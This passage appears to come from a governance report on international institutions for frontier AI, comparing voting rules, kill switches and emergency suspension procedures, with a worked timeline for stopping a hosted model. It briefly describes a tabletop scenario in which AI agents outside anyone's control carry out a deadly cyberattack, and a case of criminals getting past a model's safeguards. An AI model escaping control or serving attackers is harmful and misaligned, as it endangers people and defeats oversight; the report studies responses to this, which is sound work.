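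Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to decide quickly, without the long search for consensus that has slowed other joint projects. Appointed managers would run it with considerable freedom, under the members' oversight. In their memo, they don't specify voting shares, a voting rule or terms for leaving, and they let the founders choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them openly. That choice would determine what the members could decide later, because they could suspend a model only if they ran it centrally.

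Such a partnership would give its members an alternative if the US government withdrew an American model again, but no say in the withdrawal. The project would also depend on American chips for years, so the United States could slow it down.

### How did Intelsat divide the votes?

Weighted voting can give a dominant country most of the power but not all of it. The closest precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, the United States had the technology and money to build the system alone. But it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

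In August 1964, the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the satellite system. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic and long domestic calls, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii. Including the domestic calls helped give the United States 60.1% of the votes. Its share would shrink as new members joined, but never below 50.5%, so the other members could not outvote it.

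For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The votes of Canada, Japan and Australia were then enough, so the Europeans could delay a launch for two months but not block it permanently.

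The Europeans accepted these terms because they had no satellites of their own to bargain with, and because the United States promised to renegotiate. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system. They also let members set up separate satellite systems under an agreed procedure. COMSAT gave up its management role over the following years. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade and became a private company in 2001.

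This history is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes accept a rule that obliges it to find partners. The negotiations took only two years, which suggests that a small group can agree quickly if it postpones the hardest questions. The cut from 60.1% to 40% suggests that a promise to renegotiate can be worth having.

Intelsat is much weaker evidence about how weighted voting works in a dispute, because its members made most of their decisions unanimously. They also never had to decide within hours whether to switch off a satellite, and Intelsat's fallback after 60 days would come too late during an attack on banks. The armed forces ran their own satellites, which kept the most sensitive uses out of the joint system. Governments could not separate out the sensitive uses of frontier AI as easily, because a model that is good at writing software is usually also good at finding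 ways to break into it.

### Nine founders and 52% of the votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an AI project modeled on Intelsat and includes a draft treaty. The proposal is tentative, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies to develop the models. Each country's votes would be proportional to its share in the project.

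| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries "in good standing" | 10% |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23%, with no votes for companies |

Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes, which the United States would hold, so it could make them alone. Major decisions, including deploying a model and releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

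If every share in the table carried a vote, the United States and the eight other founders would together have 67%, just over the two-thirds needed. But companies get no votes, and the project would sell the last 23% of shares in stages. If only the shares that members and countries in good standing already hold count at first, the United States would have 52 of 77 points, or 67.5%. It would then have a two-thirds majority by itself, and only the requirement for six founders would restrain it. The draft treaty in the appendix omits that requirement, so its wording might let the United States publish a model's weights against the wishes of every ally.

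This is probably an oversight. Intelsat's negotiators avoided the problem by requiring another 12.5% of the vote on top of the American share, however large that share was.

The draft lists "when to deploy a model" as a major decision but does not mention withdrawing one. If a withdrawal counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could order it within minutes, while returning the model to service might require a two-thirds majority. Fable's 18 days offline are a reason to make restoring a model easier.

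Forethought would supplement voting with controls meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has succeeded. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, which engineers could decrypt only if six founders agreed. But this encryption would not protect the usable copy that runs the model. President Trump's opposition to American data centres abroad also makes it harder to imagine half of the computers being outside the United States.

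### Bodies that approve without building

Governments could instead agree on how to supervise companies while letting them keep building models. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries without examining companies or individual models. It would check whether each country's regulator meets shared standards and enforces them, much as international bodies already do in aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering.

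In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack summarise a plan in which countries certified as meeting shared standards would refuse to import goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling them specialised chips. They suggest that a few major countries could start with a very partial agreement on standards and rely on the trade restrictions to draw in the rest. The plan excludes military and intelligence systems. Belfield proposes a related International AI Agency, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectors, with access to advanced chips as the reward for compliance.

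Certification is slow by design. It could ensure that every member's regulator has a duty officer, an emergency power and an obligation to warn the others, but the organisation itself would have no decisions to make during an emergency.

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend a conditional treaty under which AI safety institutes would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, the participating states would have to pause its development. The treaty would make no exception for an international laboratory like MAGIC, and would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. They think it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

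They do not state how many institutes must agree before a pause, so an institute might be able to protect its own country's developer. Researchers also disagree about which models a treaty should cover. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations, so the strictest threshold is one ten-thousandth of the most lenient.

Mutual recognition among allied reviewers would require the fewest new institutions and procedures. Each government would still make its own decision, so none could be outvoted. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to need mutual recognition anyway, because an institute may get deep access to a model only if a company in its own country developed it. For the same reason, the American institute would judge most of the leading models on behalf of all the allies, much as the FAA once judged the Boeing 737 MAX on behalf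 of other countries. Recognition would be safer if the allies limited it to models that a second institute had also tested.

### What happens if a member refuses or leaves?

Most of these plans rely on chips and trade to hold the members together. Under Forethought's draft, a country that trained models above 10^27 operations without permission would lose its good standing and, with it, all trade in AI products. A country in good standing would get cheap access to the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty, which would give New Zealand a strong reason to stay.

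Trade sanctions work best against the countries that matter least to the result, so the threat of them would be a weak reason for the United States to stay in the project. If it left and took half of the project's computers with it, the other eight founders could refuse to buy American AI, but they would cut themselves off from the best models and many of the chips. Certification has the same weakness, since few countries would dare to declare the American regulator unfit and ban American products.

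Allies have no vote in Belfield's partnership, so their main protection is the right to leave. They have more leverage if they leave together. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes the chips. But an embargo would take months to have an effect, because the data centres already have their chips. It could influence the terms of the next model, but not a decision that Washington had just made.

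Forethought's draft has no withdrawal clause, but its terms are temporary. Members must negotiate permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The 1964 satellite agreement also left permanent terms for later. All sides then expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could wait. But if AI speeds up its own development, the leading country may be further ahead when the talks begin, and it would have less reason to make concessions.

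A treaty could deal in advance with the simpler problems of a member leaving. It could require a year's notice, keep the member's security obligations in force after it leaves, and let the others replace its part of the key. If nine founders each held one part and decrypting the weights took six, the project could still decrypt them after three founders left, but not after four.

### Is a coalition of democracies a good idea?

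Critics of a joint project worry that it would concentrate power. Belfield concedes that his partnership might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one. He replies that rising costs are already pushing developers out, and that several governments watching each other are harder to corrupt than one government or one company. Forethought adds that countries afraid of being dominated will insist on checks and balances. These are good arguments against a purely American project, but they are less convincing against regulated private companies, and Forethought lists concentrated power among its own doubts about that comparison. While Fable was offline, its users could switch to a competitor's model, which would have been impossible with a single worldwide project.

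The United States would dominate any coalition it joined. Forethought replies that it will dominate anyway, so its allies should compare the 52% of the votes it would hold in the coalition with the 100% it has now. The allies could also improve the terms by forming a group before they negotiate, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. Belfield thinks they could threaten to build a project without the United States, but doubts the threat would be credible because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection. Forethought's argument holds as long as the allies can block something, so for deployment decisions the rule about six founders matters far more to them than a few extra percentage points of the vote.

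Belfield would exclude China because he considers the risk of espionage unacceptable. China might respond by racing or by threatening the project, so he proposes to reassure it with inspections like those in arms-control treaties and with evidence that there are no secret training runs. Forethought would let China buy in later as an ordinary member, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make this easier. Neither proposal would give China much influence over what the project builds. In 2025 China proposed its own institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) argues for it. A coalition of democracies could decide on its own models without China, but it could not prevent a Chinese company from publishing dangerous weights. For that problem, a narrow treaty with Beijing would be more useful than a larger coalition.

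Joint decisions also take longer. Forethought accepts that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one and might fall behind its competitors. The usual remedies are to let managers take routine decisions and to keep the group small. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* notes that unanimity is slow but brings high compliance. If an AI coalition instead outvoted Germany, for example, German data centres might be slow to comply.

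The weakest replies concern democratic control. Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) argues that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of powerful AI, but the proposal gives neither the public nor any parliament a say. MAGIC's scientists would also work in separate compartments and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Forethought admits that the nine founding countries in its proposal are unrepresentative and that this is unjust to most of the world's population. To compensate, it sets aside 10% for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with almost 18% of the world's people, would receive about 0.9%, while a seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment.

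Belfield argues more convincingly that parliaments in several countries would debate such an expensive project, whereas the US government hid the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, even from Congress. He also calls for oversight by Congress and the courts, which would make the project accountable to Americans. The allies' parliaments would need similar powers to question their own countries' representatives. The bodies that only approve models have an advantage in accountability, because elected national governments would still make and enforce the rules.

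The table compares the plans by what each institution would do.

| Proposal | Members | Who decides | Who controls the model or computers | Speed | If a member refuses or leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Builds models** | | | | | |
| MAGIC | Any country that signs | No voting rule given | The consortium, at a secure neutral site | No deadline given | Countries that break the ban lose AI chips; no exit terms |
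| Middle-power partnership | Bridge powers outside the US and China | Left to the founders | The partnership, at a few core sites | Fast decisions are a goal; no deadline | No exit terms |
| US-led allied partnership | The US, allies and companies | The US, after notifying or consulting | The partnership, on computers in the US | As fast as Washington | Allies may withdraw |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others can buy in | Simple majority; two-thirds of votes and of founders for major decisions | Half of the computers in the US; founders share keys and kill switches | Fast if the US can decide alone; slower for deployment | Countries that train without permission lose AI trade; no exit clause |
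| **Only approves** | | | | | |
| International AI Organization | States that meet its standards | Certification against shared standards | Companies, under national regulators | Too slow for emergencies | Uncertified states lose trade |
| Conditional treaty | States, including the US and China | Safety institutes; number needed not stated | Developers; states enforce a pause | Depends on the tests | Each state must enforce the pause itself |
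| Mutual recognition | Governments that trust each other's testers | Each government for itself | Companies, under national law | Hours, if results are ready | A government stops accepting the other's results |

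## How would an urgent decision pass through different structures?

Most proposals for joint AI institutions leave out the first hours of an emergency. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, a catalogue of international initiatives, lists none for responding to AI emergencies. Exercises with officials and studies of past crises give some idea of what would go wrong. Governments could avoid much of it with a procedure that lets any one of them briefly pause a hosted model and requires the group to decide the same day whether to continue the pause. But this works reliably only if the developer's home country has written the procedure into law.

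### When have governments cooperated in a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, compares three crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries quickly lent to banks and guaranteed their debts. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, and a new Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker forum of regulators.

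In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. British companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre shared information quickly and informally, but some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. By evening, an independent researcher had stopped the spread when he or she bought a domain name. Britain then reformed its crisis response, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction.

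Covid-19 did far more harm and produced even less cooperation. The World Health Organization declared an emergency in January 2020 but could not enforce anything. Governments competed for vaccines and argued about the virus's origin.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the response of 2008 succeeded because four conditions held at once:

- The crisis hurt all the major economies in much the same way.
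- Institutions that could respond already existed.
- Officials understood what was causing the damage.
- A few authorities could act without waiting for everyone's consent.

Three crises cannot show which of these conditions matter most, since 2008 had all four and the pandemic had almost none. The study also mainly covers rules that governments adopt in the months and years after a crisis. Still, the conditions fit what happened in June 2026, three months after the study came out. Washington could act alone, but officials and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon had found, and no joint institution existed.

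Governments can't control how evenly a crisis hurts them, but they can prepare to make joint decisions. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements in advance. The United States wrote a full draft of the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases years before other governments were ready to accept it. Chatham House also recommends giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, setting up rapid-response teams among allies, and creating temporary powers that take effect under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts.

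### Rehearsing an AI emergency

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet that had publicly backed a frontier model called FlowGPT. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. Halfway through, an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards appeared, and the officials lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

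The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. They also found international negotiations too slow to help. That last finding is weaker than the others, since everyone in a session belonged to the same imaginary cabinet and did not have to bargain with a real foreign government.

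RAND, the American research organisation whose European branch helped develop these exercises, has run many more in its "Day After" series. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in roughly its first year. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of the series' exercises. The players advised the US president after a simulated cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out.

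The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also preferred to shut down only the riskiest systems, but did not know which ones those were or whether the government could do this. All four groups wanted diplomatic channels ready before the crisis.

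Other exercises in the series raised similar problems. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which 119 participants faced a pandemic from an AI-generated virus. A central issue was whether to restrict AI models or act against the people misusing them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players struggled to identify an attacker in time, and the United States and its allies lacked ways to coordinate a response.

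These results show what informed people ask for under pressure, but not whether it would work. Only 17 of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

*Intelligence Rising* is a longer game in which teams play the United States, China and large AI companies. Each turn covers about two years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games. Government teams usually reacted late, and few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. When teams did reach such an agreement, the facilitator secretly asked each one whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Agreements drafted hurriedly near the end of a game often collapsed within minutes.

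This is a useful warning but weak evidence about real governments. Three of the paper's four authors had helped design the game and ruled on the players' moves while running it. Most of the groups that played came from universities, training courses, think tanks and AI companies, and none of the groups the paper lists was a government body.

Companies and governments have also rehearsed together. In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA held a four-hour exercise with more than 50 experts from both, the first federal exercise on an AI security incident, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reported that leading AI companies now run their own private disaster rehearsals. None of these exercises seems to have measured how long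 several governments and a developer need to stop a model together, so the times in the following case are invented.

### Friday at noon

Suppose criminals get past the safeguards of Tern, the hosted model from the earlier example, and use it to break into payment systems. Five governments are affected. Country A is home to the developer, and B hosts the servers. C's banks are under attack, D's hospitals rely on Tern, and E's testing institute already has access to the model. At noon on a Friday, C sends the other four a report with its computer logs.

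| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Duty officers answer the phone | 15 minutes |
| A duty officer decides on a temporary measure | 30 minutes |
| E's institute tries to repeat the failure | 3 hours |
| Ministers decide after seeing the result | 2 hours |
| C drafts a proposal for the group | 30 minutes |
| Silence period | 6 hours |
| A's ministry sends the company an order | 30 minutes |
| The company carries out the order | 2 hours |

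For simplicity, all five countries are in the same time zone. Two hours for the company may be optimistic, since Anthropic could have taken up to four and a half hours in June.

**A lead government that must consult.** A calls the others, who answer by 12:15, and E's institute starts testing. The other governments can comment while the test runs. The result arrives at 3:15, A's minister decides at 5:15, and the ministry sends the order at 5:45. Tern is off at 7:45 p.m.

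Under **a council that decides by majority and lets any member impose a 72-hour suspension**, C's duty officer suspends Tern at 12:30 p.m. based on C's own report. A's ministry sends the order at 1:00, and Tern is off at 3:00. The ministers vote at 5:15, after receiving the test result. If E has confirmed the failure and a majority decides to block only requests about hacking, A's ministry sends the new order at 5:45, and D's hospitals have Tern back by 7:45.

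**A unanimous council with a silence procedure.** The members wait for E's result, and C circulates a proposal at 3:45. Nobody objects by 9:45, so A's ministry sends the order at 10:15. Tern is off at 12:15 on Saturday morning.

The council with the 72-hour power is the fastest because C can act before the test is finished, not because the council votes by majority. If A, as lead government, had the same power and heard the others' comments during its duty officer's half hour, Tern would be off at 3:15 p.m., only 15 minutes later than under the council.

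The next table shows when Tern goes off if one government cannot be reached or opposes the suspension.

| | Lead government | Majority council with 72-hour power | Unanimous council with silence procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone reachable and in favour** | 7:45 p.m. Friday | 3:00 p.m. Friday | 12:15 a.m. Saturday |
| **D unreachable** | 7:45 p.m. Friday | 3:00 p.m. Friday | 12:15 a.m. Saturday |
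| **A unreachable until 8 a.m. Saturday** | 12:30 p.m. Saturday | 10:30 a.m. Saturday | 10:30 a.m. Saturday |
| **D opposed** | 7:45 p.m. Friday | 3:00 p.m. Friday | 9:15 a.m. Saturday with a compromise; otherwise never |
| **A opposed** | Never | 3:00 p.m. Friday if A obeys the rules; otherwise never | Never |

If D does not answer, the decision takes no longer under any of the structures, as long as an unanswered call counts as consultation. Under the silence procedure, though, D's hospitals could lose Tern at midnight before anyone in D's government knew about the proposal.

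If D is opposed, a lead government can hear its objections and go ahead anyway, and the majority council can outvote it. Under the silence procedure, D can stop the proposal by objecting just before 9:45 p.m. If the others need three hours to draft an exception for hospitals and then wait another six hours for objections, Tern is switched off at 9:15 the next morning. If D objects to the revised proposal too, Tern stays on.

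A's absence delays every structure until Saturday, because only A can give the developer an order. B could tell the data centre to disconnect the servers, and on the same assumptions they would be off at 3:15 p.m. on Friday. But D's hospitals would also lose Tern, and B could not order a narrower measure.

### Who gives the company its order?

In all three structures, an official in country A signs the order under A's law. A council's vote can bind the governments that signed the agreement, but not Tern's developer. A's legislature would therefore have to pass a law that requires the ministry to issue an order when it receives a valid notice from the council. The law should also set a maximum length for the suspension and the penalty for disobeying. Without such a law, the ministry's order could face the same legal doubts as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic.

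The law could instead make the council's notice directly binding on the developer. This would save half an hour and work even if A's phone went unanswered. But few legislatures would let a foreign duty officer give orders to a domestic company, and in the United States such a law would probably face a constitutional challenge.

The developer could also promise in a contract to obey the council's notices. Governments could arrange this within weeks, without waiting for a legislature. But the developer could break the contract and pay damages if it thought a suspension would cost more.

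The other governments can give orders only under their own laws and within their own territory, so none of them could make the developer change Tern's filters for users everywhere.

### What should the agreement say?

The members need a written trigger so that they don't spend Friday afternoon debating whether this is an emergency. For Tern, the trigger could be evidence that a safeguard has failed and that attackers can now do something serious that they could not do with other available tools. Without the second condition, any jailbreak would meet the trigger, and a government could stop any model at any time. Amazon's finding about Fable would probably not have met this trigger.

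The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an opinion piece from a libertarian think tank, makes a similar argument about American state governors. A governor should need objective findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, before declaring an AI emergency. Public anxiety or a company's internal warning should not be enough. A joint procedure could reasonably require less evidence at first and more later. C's logs could justify three days, but an extension should require a second institute to reproduce the failure.

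Each government needs a duty officer who answers at any hour, a deputy, and a short list of things they may do without calling a minister. The limits make this delegation acceptable, as they do for the authority NATO delegates to its commanders. A duty officer could suspend a hosted model for 72 hours or order a milder measure, but could not extend a suspension or approve the release of a model's weights.

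The officer should have to choose the narrowest restriction that would stop the harm. If C's logs show 40 criminal accounts, closing them might be enough for the first night, though the criminals could open new ones. If nobody knows how the attackers are getting in, the officer may have to stop everything and let the ministers narrow the order in the evening.

Narrow measures also need preparation, as the players in the Robot Insurgency exercises found. Tern's developer would have to keep a current list of hospitals and other essential users, and have a tested way to keep serving them. It could also build what Chatham House calls circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce dangerous output. Unlike a kill switch, these leave the rest of the service running.

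Every order should expire automatically. The Cato Institute proposes that a governor's emergency declaration lapse unless the legislature approves it within a short period, such as 14 days, and that each renewal require a new vote and new evidence. The proposal draws on the pandemic, when Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Two weeks would be too long for a model that people in fifty countries depend on. After the first 72 hours, a majority of the council could extend Tern's suspension by a week at a time.

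The duty officer should send written reasons with the order. Half a page is enough to explain what failed, what the evidence is, why a milder measure would not work and when the order ends. If some of the evidence is secret, the developer should at least get enough detail to find the fault.

The developer, and any government whose people have lost the service, should be able to appeal. Three experts who had no part in the original finding could decide the appeal within 24 hours, while the order stays in force. A's courts could later review whether the order was lawful and award compensation. They are unlikely to rule before the 72-hour suspension ends on Monday afternoon, so compensation may matter more to the developer than a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

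Restoration needs its own rule, or it could take weeks, as it did in June. Tern should return when the suspension expires, unless three of the five governments vote to keep it off. If they do, they should state what the developer has to repair. E's institute would then check only that the reported method and simple variations of it no longer work. The governments could also restore the hospitals' access first.

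### Would it survive a false alarm?

Suppose C has misread its logs, and the thieves were using another model. E's institute finds nothing, the ministers vote at 5:15 p.m. to lift the suspension, and Tern is back at 7:45, four and three-quarter hours after its users lost access.

If C is right, the suspension ends the attack four and three-quarter hours earlier than a lead government that waits for the test would have done. Say that an hour of attack does 10 units of harm and an hour of normal service brings 1 unit of benefit. With *p* as the probability that C is right, the early suspension is worthwhile if

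4.75 × 10*p* > 4.75 × (1 − *p*),

which means if *p* is above 9%. C's duty officer can therefore reasonably act on a report that is probably wrong.

But if the ministers go home for the weekend and let the suspension run its course, a false alarm costs 72 hours of service. The condition becomes

4.75 × 10*p* > 72 × (1 − *p*),

and *p* has to be above 60%. The same-day vote makes it sensible to let one official stop a model on early evidence. A group that can't promise such a vote should make its emergency suspensions much shorter than 72 hours.

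### What if a government abuses the procedure or ignores it?

E might have its own developer that competes with Tern's. On the morning Tern's developer hopes to sign a large customer, E could suspend the model over a trivial flaw. The other members could end the suspension by evening, and E would have to put its reasons in writing, but the customer might already have gone elsewhere.

The members could suspend E's emergency power for a year if a majority finds that it invented or withheld evidence. They should not punish honest mistakes, because C might then hesitate over a report that has a 20% chance of being right. E would also be less tempted to misuse this power if it had to share the cost of compensating Tern's users.

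A could also abuse the procedure against a company that its leaders dislike. The council would make this harder because A would need two other votes to extend a suspension. But A could still use its ordinary export controls or purchasing bans, as Washington did against Anthropic. The allies could ask A to promise to suspend hosted models for safety reasons only through the council. A would probably refuse, or insist on a national security exception that could cover almost anything.

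The countries outside the council have a different complaint. Forty-five of the fifty countries where people use Tern would have no vote. Wilkinson and colleagues note that after 2008, poorer countries had little influence on banking rules that affected them. The council could at least send its notices to every country at the same time and let any country submit evidence or appeal.

The most serious failure would be for A to ignore the result. If C imposed a suspension and A's ministry did not send the order, everyone would know within hours because Tern would still be answering questions. This is an advantage over *Intelligence Rising*, where teams could often cheat in secret. But detecting the breach would not protect C's banks. B could disconnect the servers if A's developer still used them, and the others could stop giving A evidence from their own networks. Although the threat of losing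 that evidence would not stop the thieves on Friday night, it might influence A's next decision.

A law in country A would help more, because a ministry that ignored a valid notice would be breaking domestic law, and a judge there could order it to comply. The law would be most useful at the end of a suspension. Even if A's government wanted to keep Tern off after the others had voted to restore it, the order would expire at 3:00 p.m. on Monday, and the developer could turn the model back on without anyone's signature.
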